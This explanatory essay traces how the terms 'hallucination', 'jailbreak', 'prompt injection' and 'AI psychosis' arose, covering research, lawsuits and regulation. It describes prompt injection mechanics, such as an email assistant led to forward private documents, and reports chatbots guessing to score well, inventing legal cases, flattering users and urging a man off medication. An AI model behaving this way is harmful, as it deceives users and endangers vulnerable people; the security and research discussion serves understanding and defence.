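Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. Their paper explains such errors in two steps, one for each main stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting. One calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and an error otherwise. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

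$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is how often the model missorts statements when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after this stage.

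Birthdays illustrate the result. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A name doesn't reveal the date, so a model that never saw the date cannot sort the right one from the wrong ones, and err_sort is large. The model will therefore produce wrong birthdays, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

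A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its output would no longer resemble the text it learned from. Later training could teach it to give that answer only when it is unsure. This has not fully worked, and the second step of the argument is about why.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than declining to answer even when $p$ is small. Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

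They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline.

The scoring rule determines which of the two OpenAI models in the table ranks higher. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24 to 22. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51.

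The mathematics shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it does not show how much of the false output in current chatbots comes from that reward. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter because developers use them to train models or to decide which models look best. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate them by experiment. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest response to each is different.

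The proposal has influenced research. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that answer questions from a supplied collection of documents, and subtracted four points for each wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks a year after the OpenAI paper and found that none rewarded a model for declining to answer.

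This explanation treats hallucination as a predictable result of how people train and test models, rather than a mysterious lapse. It also places little responsibility on any one company. Kalai and colleagues sensibly want the whole field to change its leaderboards, but a company does not have to wait for that. OpenAI had already released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave up two points of accuracy and cut wrong answers by about two-thirds.

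### An official name that few people used

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the Generative AI Profile, a guide to the risks of generative AI. It lists "confabulation" among 12 risks and defines it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users. NIST mentions "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names, and notes in a footnote the concern that both words attribute human qualities to software.

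NIST replaced "hallucination" with "confabulation" but did not narrow the category. Its term includes answers that depart from the prompt or contradict something the system said earlier, so it is much broader than the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues study. Swapping the two words throughout a safety report would usually not require changing any of the numbers.

Few people seem to have followed NIST in using "confabulation". OpenAI's 2025 paper, Artificial Analysis's published rates and the 2026 medical reviews all use "hallucination". Even Farquhar and colleagues, who define confabulation carefully, put "hallucinations" in their title. NIST's profile is voluntary, and by the time it appeared the public had been using "hallucination" for more than a year. The psychiatrists who still argue for "confabulation", such as de Boer and colleagues, mostly cite clinical reasons.

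### Who answers for an invented case?

The best-known early harm came in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca by Roberto Mata, who said a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. His lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they supplied text that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

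Castel had described the material as "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". A federal rule already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and these lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them, so he could punish them without a theory of AI error. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but the lawyers had a duty to check what it gave them.

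Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. It had passed 1,000 entries by the spring of 2026. Most concern invented citations, but the database also covers false quotations and real cases that do not support the argument. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. The total is a minimum, since an invented case enters the database only if someone notices it and a court writes about it. Some of the growth must also reflect judges and opposing lawyers learning to check for these errors.

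The word "hallucination" probably helped with that. Judges had a familiar name for a mistake that would otherwise have looked like a series of unconnected frauds, and Charlotin had a heading to collect them under. The word also made ignorance a poor excuse, because by 2025 a lawyer could hardly claim never to have heard that chatbots invent cases. But the penalties came from rules older than the technology.

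Some critics think the word shifts responsibility away from companies. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, noted that "the AI, not the user" is the one hallucinating. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, a 2025 United Nations University article, that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by making a predictable fault look like a charming human quirk. An essay in The Wire Science also blames design, arguing that ChatGPT is working as its makers intended when it gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion.

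In the citation cases, the blame went to whoever had filed the document, not to the AI. This leaves the developer out, as Marwala fears, but the reason is mostly legal. A judge can fine the lawyer who signed a brief, but the company that made the lawyer's software is not a party to the case. Calling the citations "fabrications" would not have changed that.

Defamation suits test the developer's responsibility more directly. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The complaint did not mention Walters. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

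The court gave several independent reasons. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had reason to doubt the answer, and soon established that it was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. It noted the company's efforts to reduce errors, and reasoned that holding it liable merely for releasing a system that can make mistakes would amount to liability without fault. Finally, Walters had not shown any damage, since Riehl never published the claim.

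The fame of the term "hallucination" can help a defendant here, because the more widely people know that chatbots hallucinate, the easier it is to argue that nobody should have believed one. But the court relied on what Riehl himself had seen and done, and a plain warning about "errors" would have helped OpenAI about as much.

*Walters* was also an unusually weak case, because the only person who read the falsehood did not believe it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated search summary that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked, and Google will need a stronger defence than the argument that everyone knows AI hallucinates.

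## "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection": two names borrowed from computer security

Researchers had used "hallucination" loosely for decades before it reached the public. "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" come from computer security, which has fairly settled ideas about who is attacking, who is defending and what counts as a fix. Some of those ideas carried over with the terms, but not all of them fit language models.

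### From phones to chatbots

The first iPhone ran only the software Apple had put on it, and owners began jailbreaking it within weeks of its release in June 2007. The term was partly technical, since Unix programmers already called a walled-off part of a computer a "jail". It also implied that Apple had locked up something that belonged to the customer, which made breaking the lock seem more like liberation than burglary.

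ChatGPT users kept the rebellious tone when they borrowed the word in late 2022, but they did not own the system they were jailbreaking, which ran on its developer's computers. The restriction was also much less like a lock. An iPhone checks whether a program has Apple's approval and applies the same rule every time. A model's refusal is a tendency acquired in training, stronger for some requests than for others, and it can fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. (Many companies add separate filters that screen messages, which are somewhat more like locks.)

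The term "jailbreak" affects who gets the blame. It suggests that the user did something wrong by deliberately getting past a safeguard that was basically sound. That is too generous to the developer if the model's refusals were unreliable to begin with.

### Naming a flaw in a day

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. That month Riley Goodside posted examples in which text supplied by a user made GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, abandon the task its programmer had set. The next day the programmer and blogger Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), where he argued that the problem was a security flaw and not just an interesting trick.

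The flaw comes from the way developers build software on a language model. To make a translation service, for example, a developer writes an instruction, and the program combines it with the customer's text and sends both to the model as a single piece of text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's words from the customer's. If the customer's text includes an instruction, the model may follow that one instead.

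Willison saw the same mistake in an old flaw called SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a website visitor types, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, as a "parameterised query", so that the database never treats the text as a command.

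In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison says he did not discover the flaw in language models. He had noticed that people were discussing an attack with no name, and he had a blog where he could name it. The Economist, in a passage he quotes, credits him "and others independently" with the term. An earlier report had described the problem as command execution, so security people had begun to worry about it before the name existed.

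The name still helped the worry spread. Four days after Willison's post, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained prompt injection to hobbyist engineers by comparing it with SQL injection, which many of them already knew. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files the hijacking of a GPT-3 Twitter bot that month under the new term. By October 2024 a British minister was assuring Parliament that the government's framework for generative AI covered "Prompt Injection attacks", in an answer that Willison reproduced.

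### How the two names merged

In March 2024 Willison complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety restrictions built into a model, and "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection. If someone lets an AI assistant read their email, for example, anyone who can send them a message can also give the assistant instructions. The assistant might then forward private documents to a stranger when the user asked only for a summary.

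| Term | Who usually does it | What they get past | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone jailbreak | The phone's owner | The maker's limits on what the phone can run | Few people besides the maker |
| AI jailbreak | The chatbot's user | The model's trained refusals | The user, or people the output helps to harm |
| SQL injection | An outsider | The separation of a program's commands from its data | The website and its customers |
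| Prompt injection | An outsider, or the user | The developer's instructions to the model | The application's user or owner |

In early 2024, Willison thought prompt injection was by far the more serious of the two. He wrote that the most common risk from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and that he had not heard of a real case in which one enabled a serious crime. Models have since become much more capable, so the gap has presumably narrowed.

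Confusing the two terms affects which products people buy and which risks they ignore. A company might buy a "prompt injection" detector that was trained on jailbreaks, which would leave its email assistant exposed. Willison also found people dismissing prompt injection because they disliked AI "censorship" and wanted less restricted models. That is a reason not to care about jailbreaks, but it has no bearing on attacks that let a stranger read your email.

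Specialists confused the terms too. Schulhoff (2024) admits in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* to having long thought jailbreaking was a type of prompt injection, until a conversation on X. The security organisations OWASP and MITRE classify it that way in two of the standard catalogues of AI attacks, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* by Pillar Security, which sells security products. The company concedes that the classification has some logic, since both attacks work through carefully written input.

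Willison thinks people confuse the two terms because they guess what a new term means instead of looking up its definition. The meaning of "prompt injection" is clear to anyone who knows about SQL injection, but to everyone else it sounds like putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is roughly what a jailbreak is. He concluded that a coined term needs maintenance, like software, and that he had not done enough of it.

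Jailbreaks and prompt injections also overlap in practice. Developers write some of a chatbot's restrictions into the instructions that accompany each conversation, so a user who overrides those instructions has done both. Not every prompt injection has an attacker. Willison describes a question-answering tool that searched his own software documentation, found a sample instruction about a gerbil, and followed it.

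NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to organise these terms in a taxonomy of attacks. Willison criticised an earlier edition for treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal: to stop a system working (availability), make it work wrongly (integrity), extract information from it (privacy) or use it for something its developer has restricted (misuse). Supply chain attacks, which tamper with a model before anyone uses it, have a separate heading.

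The taxonomy's index has no entry for "jailbreak". It lists prompt injection under all four of those aims, but lists *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material such as a web page or an email, under every aim except misuse. This captures much of Willison's distinction without his vocabulary, because jailbreakers seek misuse, while people who hide instructions in emails usually have another aim.

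Vassilev and colleagues catalogue attacks, so they reasonably leave out failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw. But when a chatbot drops a refusal halfway through a long conversation with a distressed person, there may be no attacker. Someone who looked for such failures only in a catalogue like this one would not find them.

### The repair that the SQL comparison promised

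A security engineer who hears "injection" will expect a fix, because SQL injection has one. Willison's original post suggested that developers might someday send a model its instructions and its data separately, as they do with databases, though he had no idea whether this was feasible. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models.

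The name "prompt injection" continued to suggest a similarity to SQL injection. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) recalls that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". On 8 December 2025, the centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which a technical director who signs as David C calls the comparison dangerous.

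He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can fully enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying system does not separate commands from data, so these measures make attacks harder without ruling them out.

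David C would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that is tricked into acting for someone with fewer permissions. It is like a bank clerk who opens the vault because of a forged letter from the manager. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model will always be confusable to some degree.

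The new name would lead people to expect the model to be fooled and to limit what it can do afterwards, whereas people who expect a patch will install a filter and consider the job done. David C recommends dropping a model's permissions to the level of whichever party's text it is reading, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, should be able to do only what its owner would let a stranger do. If the remaining risk is too high, David C says, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

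This seems right about the remedy, but the SQL comparison was right about the cause. Both flaws come from pasting trusted and untrusted text together, and Willison was still explaining prompt injection that way in August 2025. But people who learn the cause from the name tend to infer the remedy from it too. David C's evidence is his own conversations with security professionals, many of whom had made that assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how common it is. He does have a historical reason to worry. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had built many websites on unprotected databases, and it took a decade of breaches to change their habits.

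### What copyright law did for phones but not for AI research

Jailbreaking a phone could violate Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as a phone's software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress decides on them. In 2010, over Apple's objections, the Librarian exempted people who jailbreak phones to run lawfully obtained software. A later rule extended the exemption to tablets.

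In 2024 AI researchers asked for an exemption of their own, to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, such as whether a model produces biased or sexually explicit output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) records testimony from a representative of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, and from Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Copyright owners and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs also appeared.

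Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. The standard restated in the final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024) requires evidence that the legal conditions for an exemption exist, mainly that section 1201 itself hinders lawful activity. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter found that the researchers' difficulties instead "arise from third-party control of online platforms."

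If a company closes a researcher's account for testing its model's refusals, an exemption from section 1201 would not reopen the account, because the company could stop serving a customer even if section 1201 did not exist. A phone owner, by contrast, already has the device and a copy of its software, so the law against circumvention can be the main remaining obstacle.

Perlmutter agreed that trustworthy AI was important and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, had supported an exemption, but the Librarian followed Perlmutter's advice. An official told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".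 AI jailbreaking therefore shares a name with phone jailbreaking but lacks its legal protection. The decision looks correct under current law.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues had already proposed a solution that fits the problem better. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers acting in good faith, a legal one not to sue them and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise addresses the kind of control that Perlmutter later identified. The paper also suggested that independent parties could help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't protect only friendly researchers.

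A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), addressed how researchers report the problems they find. A weakness in one company's model often exists in others, but a researcher who reports it to one company has no standard way of alerting the rest. They proposed a common reporting form, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. They also chose the word "flaw", which, unlike "jailbreak", describes something wrong with the product that its developer might be expected to fix, rather than something a user did.

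These protections remain largely voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour statement for AI research, but companies that don't want reports from outsiders can choose not to adopt it.

### What counts as a jailbreak?

The word "jailbreak" has helped researchers by giving them a common target. Companies could offer money for hitting it, as software firms have long paid for bug reports, but they had to define what counted as a jailbreak. When Anthropic tested a new set of filters with outside participants over two months, it looked for a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Nobody found one in that test, but a participant in a public challenge soon afterwards did.

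A definition like this makes results comparable, which most papers on hallucination could not do. But it is so strict that a participant who got detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would not have found a universal jailbreak. A criminal may need only one dangerous answer, so "no universal jailbreak" is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

Events in June 2026 showed that a lot can depend on the definition. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

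The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way of "jailbreaking" Fable 5. It said the evidence pointed to a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert, went further and denied that the safeguard had failed. She had read the government's report at Anthropic's request and says she was not paid for it. The testers had asked for help repairing insecure code. Fable had refused one request and carried out another with a similar purpose. Moussouris considered the second an ordinary defensive task, "the model working as intended".

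The disagreement is about the purpose of the refusal. The testers got around the restriction if Anthropic meant it to keep the model from finding vulnerabilities, but arguably not if Anthropic meant it to keep the model from helping attackers, because a programmer has to find a vulnerability to repair it. Moussouris has the stronger argument, because it is hard to see how a model could be good at fixing code without the ability that worried the government.

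The word "jailbreak" usually implies that the user is at fault, but here officials treated the jailbreak as evidence that Anthropic's product was unsafe, and did not treat the testers as wrongdoers. According to an Axios report that Willison discusses, one way to resolve the dispute was to ensure that nobody could jailbreak the models, though perfect resistance may be impossible. But the same report attributed much of the dispute to personality clashes, so it would be an overstatement to say that the models were closed because of the word. The word probably did make a narrow finding sound like a general failure, since it does not indicate how severe a flaw is.

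### The misuse defence in *Raine*

The view that the user is at fault appears most starkly in a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco in November. It argued that, to the extent anything could be called the cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's misuse and his "unauthorized", "unintended", "unforeseeable" and "improper" use of ChatGPT. Futurism and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* both quote this passage. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited usage policies forbidding the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said Raine had had suicidal thoughts before he used it.

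OpenAI also relied on a rule against bypassing its safety measures. Its business contract similarly forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which expresses the idea of a jailbreak in legal language. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way it had been programmed to act.

Edelson's reply summarizes the product-defect argument, and OpenAI had already given that argument some support. On the day the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as the model's safety training degraded. "Jailbreak" suggests that a user broke the safeguards, which is a poor description of safeguards that weaken with ordinary use. Both explanations could still be partly true of Raine's conversations.

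OpenAI's defence may be weaker because jailbreaking is so well known. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a claim over a defective product only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. This is presumably why "unforeseeable use" is on OpenAI's list. But people had been getting around ChatGPT's refusals since its first week, and AI companies run tests and pay bounties because they expect more of it. It is even easier to foresee that a teenager in distress will keep talking to a chatbot after it suggests a helpline.

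The court does not appear to have ruled on this defence. In December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

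## How "AI psychosis" was coined and spread, 2023 to 2026

Unlike "prompt injection", which Simon Willison named in a dated public post, "AI psychosis" has no clear origin. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard often gets the credit. In May 2023 he objected to calling a chatbot's errors hallucinations, and that August he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

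Østergaard had tried ChatGPT, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he describes his worry at the time as a "gut feeling". He argued that a chatbot's replies feel as if they come from a real person, although the user knows they don't, and that this conflict could feed delusions. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he had no verified cases, so he invented some. One imaginary user thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot, and another thinks they have devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet.

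Two years later, in Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), a woman said her husband believed he and an AI had to rescue the planet from climate disaster. The match is striking, but it is weaker evidence for Østergaard's hypothesis than it looks, because people had delusions about spies and saving the world long before chatbots.

The label does not seem to come from the editorial. The question in its title is whether chatbots will "generate delusions in individuals prone to psychosis", and the title of Østergaard's 2025 follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, also uses "delusions". Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, dates the first uses of the label to 2025 and credits no single person or outlet. The difference in wording matters because Østergaard treated psychosis as something the user was already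 prone to and delusions as what the chatbot might add, whereas the popular label attaches the psychosis to the AI.

Østergaard probably got the credit because journalists were looking for someone who had predicted the problem. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage grew quickly. Most of its readers apparently found it through the press, so it can't have done much to start the coverage.

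### "ChatGPT induced psychosis"

The word "psychosis" seems to have come from worried families. In spring 2025, people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum described partners and relatives who thought the chatbot was divine or had chosen them for a mission. One thread that was attracting attention in early May was titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis", according to DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They’re Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025).

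Rolling Stone interviewed some of these people for an article that month, and its headline used a non-medical phrase, "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". But Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, which retold the cases for the technology site Futurism, warned of "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" in its opening sentence. So relatives supplied the cases and an early version of the name, which reporters then spread.

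Felstiner and colleagues described naming as something injured people do for themselves. In cases of AI psychosis, somebody else usually had to do it, because a man who believes an AI has made him a prophet doesn't think he has been hurt. The relatives' phrase also assigned blame, because "induced" means that ChatGPT caused the psychosis.

One Reddit user, who had schizophrenia and was stable on medication, made a more careful complaint that ChatGPT would "continue to affirm" them if they were becoming psychotic. This criticism is about how the chatbot responds to someone who is already ill, and it could be right even if chatbots never make a healthy person psychotic.

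The phrase soon reached the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors AI incidents. By 20 May, its monitor had an entry titled *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (OECD, 2025), which cited the Reddit posts and the Rolling Stone article. In the entry's summary, which an AI program wrote, experts warn of "digital psychosis". The OECD does not present these entries as its official view, but anyone searching the monitor would now find this one under "psychosis".

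There may also have been more cases to notice that spring. OpenAI had just withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". The update, the forum threads and the name all appeared within a few weeks of each other, so we can't tell how much of the rise in reports was a response to the name.

### From "ChatGPT" to "AI"

On 10 June Futurism published a longer investigation based mainly on accounts from friends and relatives, some of whom provided screenshots. It repeated the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" and recorded a ruder one, "AI schizoposting", for rambling posts about gods and hidden realms supposedly found through ChatGPT. Futurism also considered whether obsession with ChatGPT was causing people's crises or resulting from them, and concluded that the truth was probably somewhere in between.

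Three days later the New York Times reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. As Dolan summarises the article, the chatbot told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It encouraged him to stop taking his medication and promised that he could fly if he believed it completely. Torres spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realised that something was wrong.

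By 28 June the name was in a headline, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025). The article used the name without endorsing it, referring to "what's being called 'ChatGPT psychosis'". Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had seen similar cases in his own practice. After reviewing the details of the cases in the article, he called the term "accurate", adding that he would "specifically emphasize the delusional part".

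The same article described a man with schizophrenia who stopped taking his medication and began a romance with Microsoft's Copilot. A name containing "ChatGPT" did not fit that case well, but "AI psychosis" covered every company's chatbot. It also dropped the word "induced", though readers could still easily take it to mean psychosis caused by AI.

Both Futurism articles invited readers to write in if they or a loved one had suffered a mental health crisis involving AI. This is a normal way to find sources, but it affects which cases become known. The invitation covered any such crisis, not only psychosis, and families had no reason to reply if a relative had fallen ill without a chatbot being involved. The articles are good evidence that such crises happen, but not of how often they happen.

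### Doctors and a technology executive take up the name

Keith Sakata, another San Francisco psychiatrist, posted on X on 11 August that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year "after losing touch with reality because of AI", then offered to explain what "AI psychosis" looked like. Waite (2025), in *The rise of 'AI psychosis'*, treated the phrase as Sakata's, but Sakata had put it in quotation marks, which suggests that people were already using it.

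Later reports of the same dozen patients were more cautious about cause. A Washington Post article, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer on 21 August as *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), reported that Sakata had admitted them "following excessive time spent chatting with AI". He explained there that drug use, trauma, lack of sleep and fever can all trigger psychosis. In September he told WIRED that AI had "played a significant role". "Because of AI" is a stronger claim than either, since it implies that the patients would otherwise have stayed well, which a psychiatrist could rarely know from an admission.

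The other experts in the Post's article called "AI psychosis" an informal label, comparable to "brain rot" or "doomscrolling". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories". Jon Kole, a psychiatrist and medical director of the meditation app Headspace, said the difficulty in telling what is real could include an intense relationship with an AI persona that does not match real life. That description would also cover many lonely people who are not psychotic.

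In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, published on 19 August, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, described growing concern about "AI psychosis" and what was becoming known as the "psychosis risk". But he worried most that many people, including those with no particular risk of mental illness, would come to believe that AIs were conscious and then campaign for AI rights, welfare and citizenship.

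Thinking that some future AI might be conscious is a position in an unsettled philosophical debate, unlike believing that a chatbot is God, which may well be a delusion. Suleyman says there is no evidence that today's models are conscious, but he also expects people to make claims about AI suffering that "we can't straightforwardly rebut". Such claims are poor examples of delusions, which are supposed to persist despite contrary evidence. He may be right that a movement for AI rights would be harmful, but the hospital cases aren't evidence for that.

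His essay brought the label more coverage. Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’*, defined it for Fortune's readers as paranoia or delusions about the AI systems themselves. That definition would exclude a man who became convinced, after weeks with a chatbot, that his neighbours were spies. Nolan's own example, Torres, may not fit it either, because his strangest beliefs seem to have been about himself and the nature of reality.

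The medical press followed. Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, ran a special report in October 2025. In February 2026, *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026), an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, declared that the phenomenon was "no longer just a hypothesis". It based this on media reports and personal accounts, and acknowledged that nobody had yet done a population study. This evidence seems enough to show that some people become deluded during heavy chatbot use, but it does not show that the chatbot caused the delusions, which was the hypothesis. Østergaard has been more careful. He told his university that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it.

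### Rival names

Researchers who disliked "AI psychosis" proposed alternatives. The best-known objection came from James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, in a WIRED article of 18 September 2025 headlined "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All". He proposed "AI delusional disorder" instead. Within a week, O'Toole (2025) reported his term to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, where people who study new words exchange examples, in a message titled *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

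MacCabe noted that the case reports were almost entirely about delusions. He accepted that some patients might meet the criteria for a psychotic episode, but saw "no evidence" that AI affected other features of psychosis, such as clinical hallucinations. Other patients had only delusions, a condition called delusional disorder, so he preferred the term "AI delusional disorder".

This name describes the reported symptoms better, and Pierre had stressed the same point in June. But the absence of other symptoms from early reports is weak evidence, because a wife is more likely to tell a reporter that her husband thinks he is the messiah than that his thinking has become subtly disorganised. MacCabe's word for the popular label, "misnomer", seems too strong, because the American diagnostic manual puts delusional disorder in its chapter on schizophrenia and "other psychotic disorders", as Lehrer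 points out. The word "disorder" also makes the name sound more like an official diagnosis, which it isn't.

In *Technological folie à deux*, first circulated in July 2025, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) locate the problem in the exchange between person and machine. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Like Au Yeung and colleagues, they describe a loop in which the user's belief and the chatbot's agreement reinforce each other.

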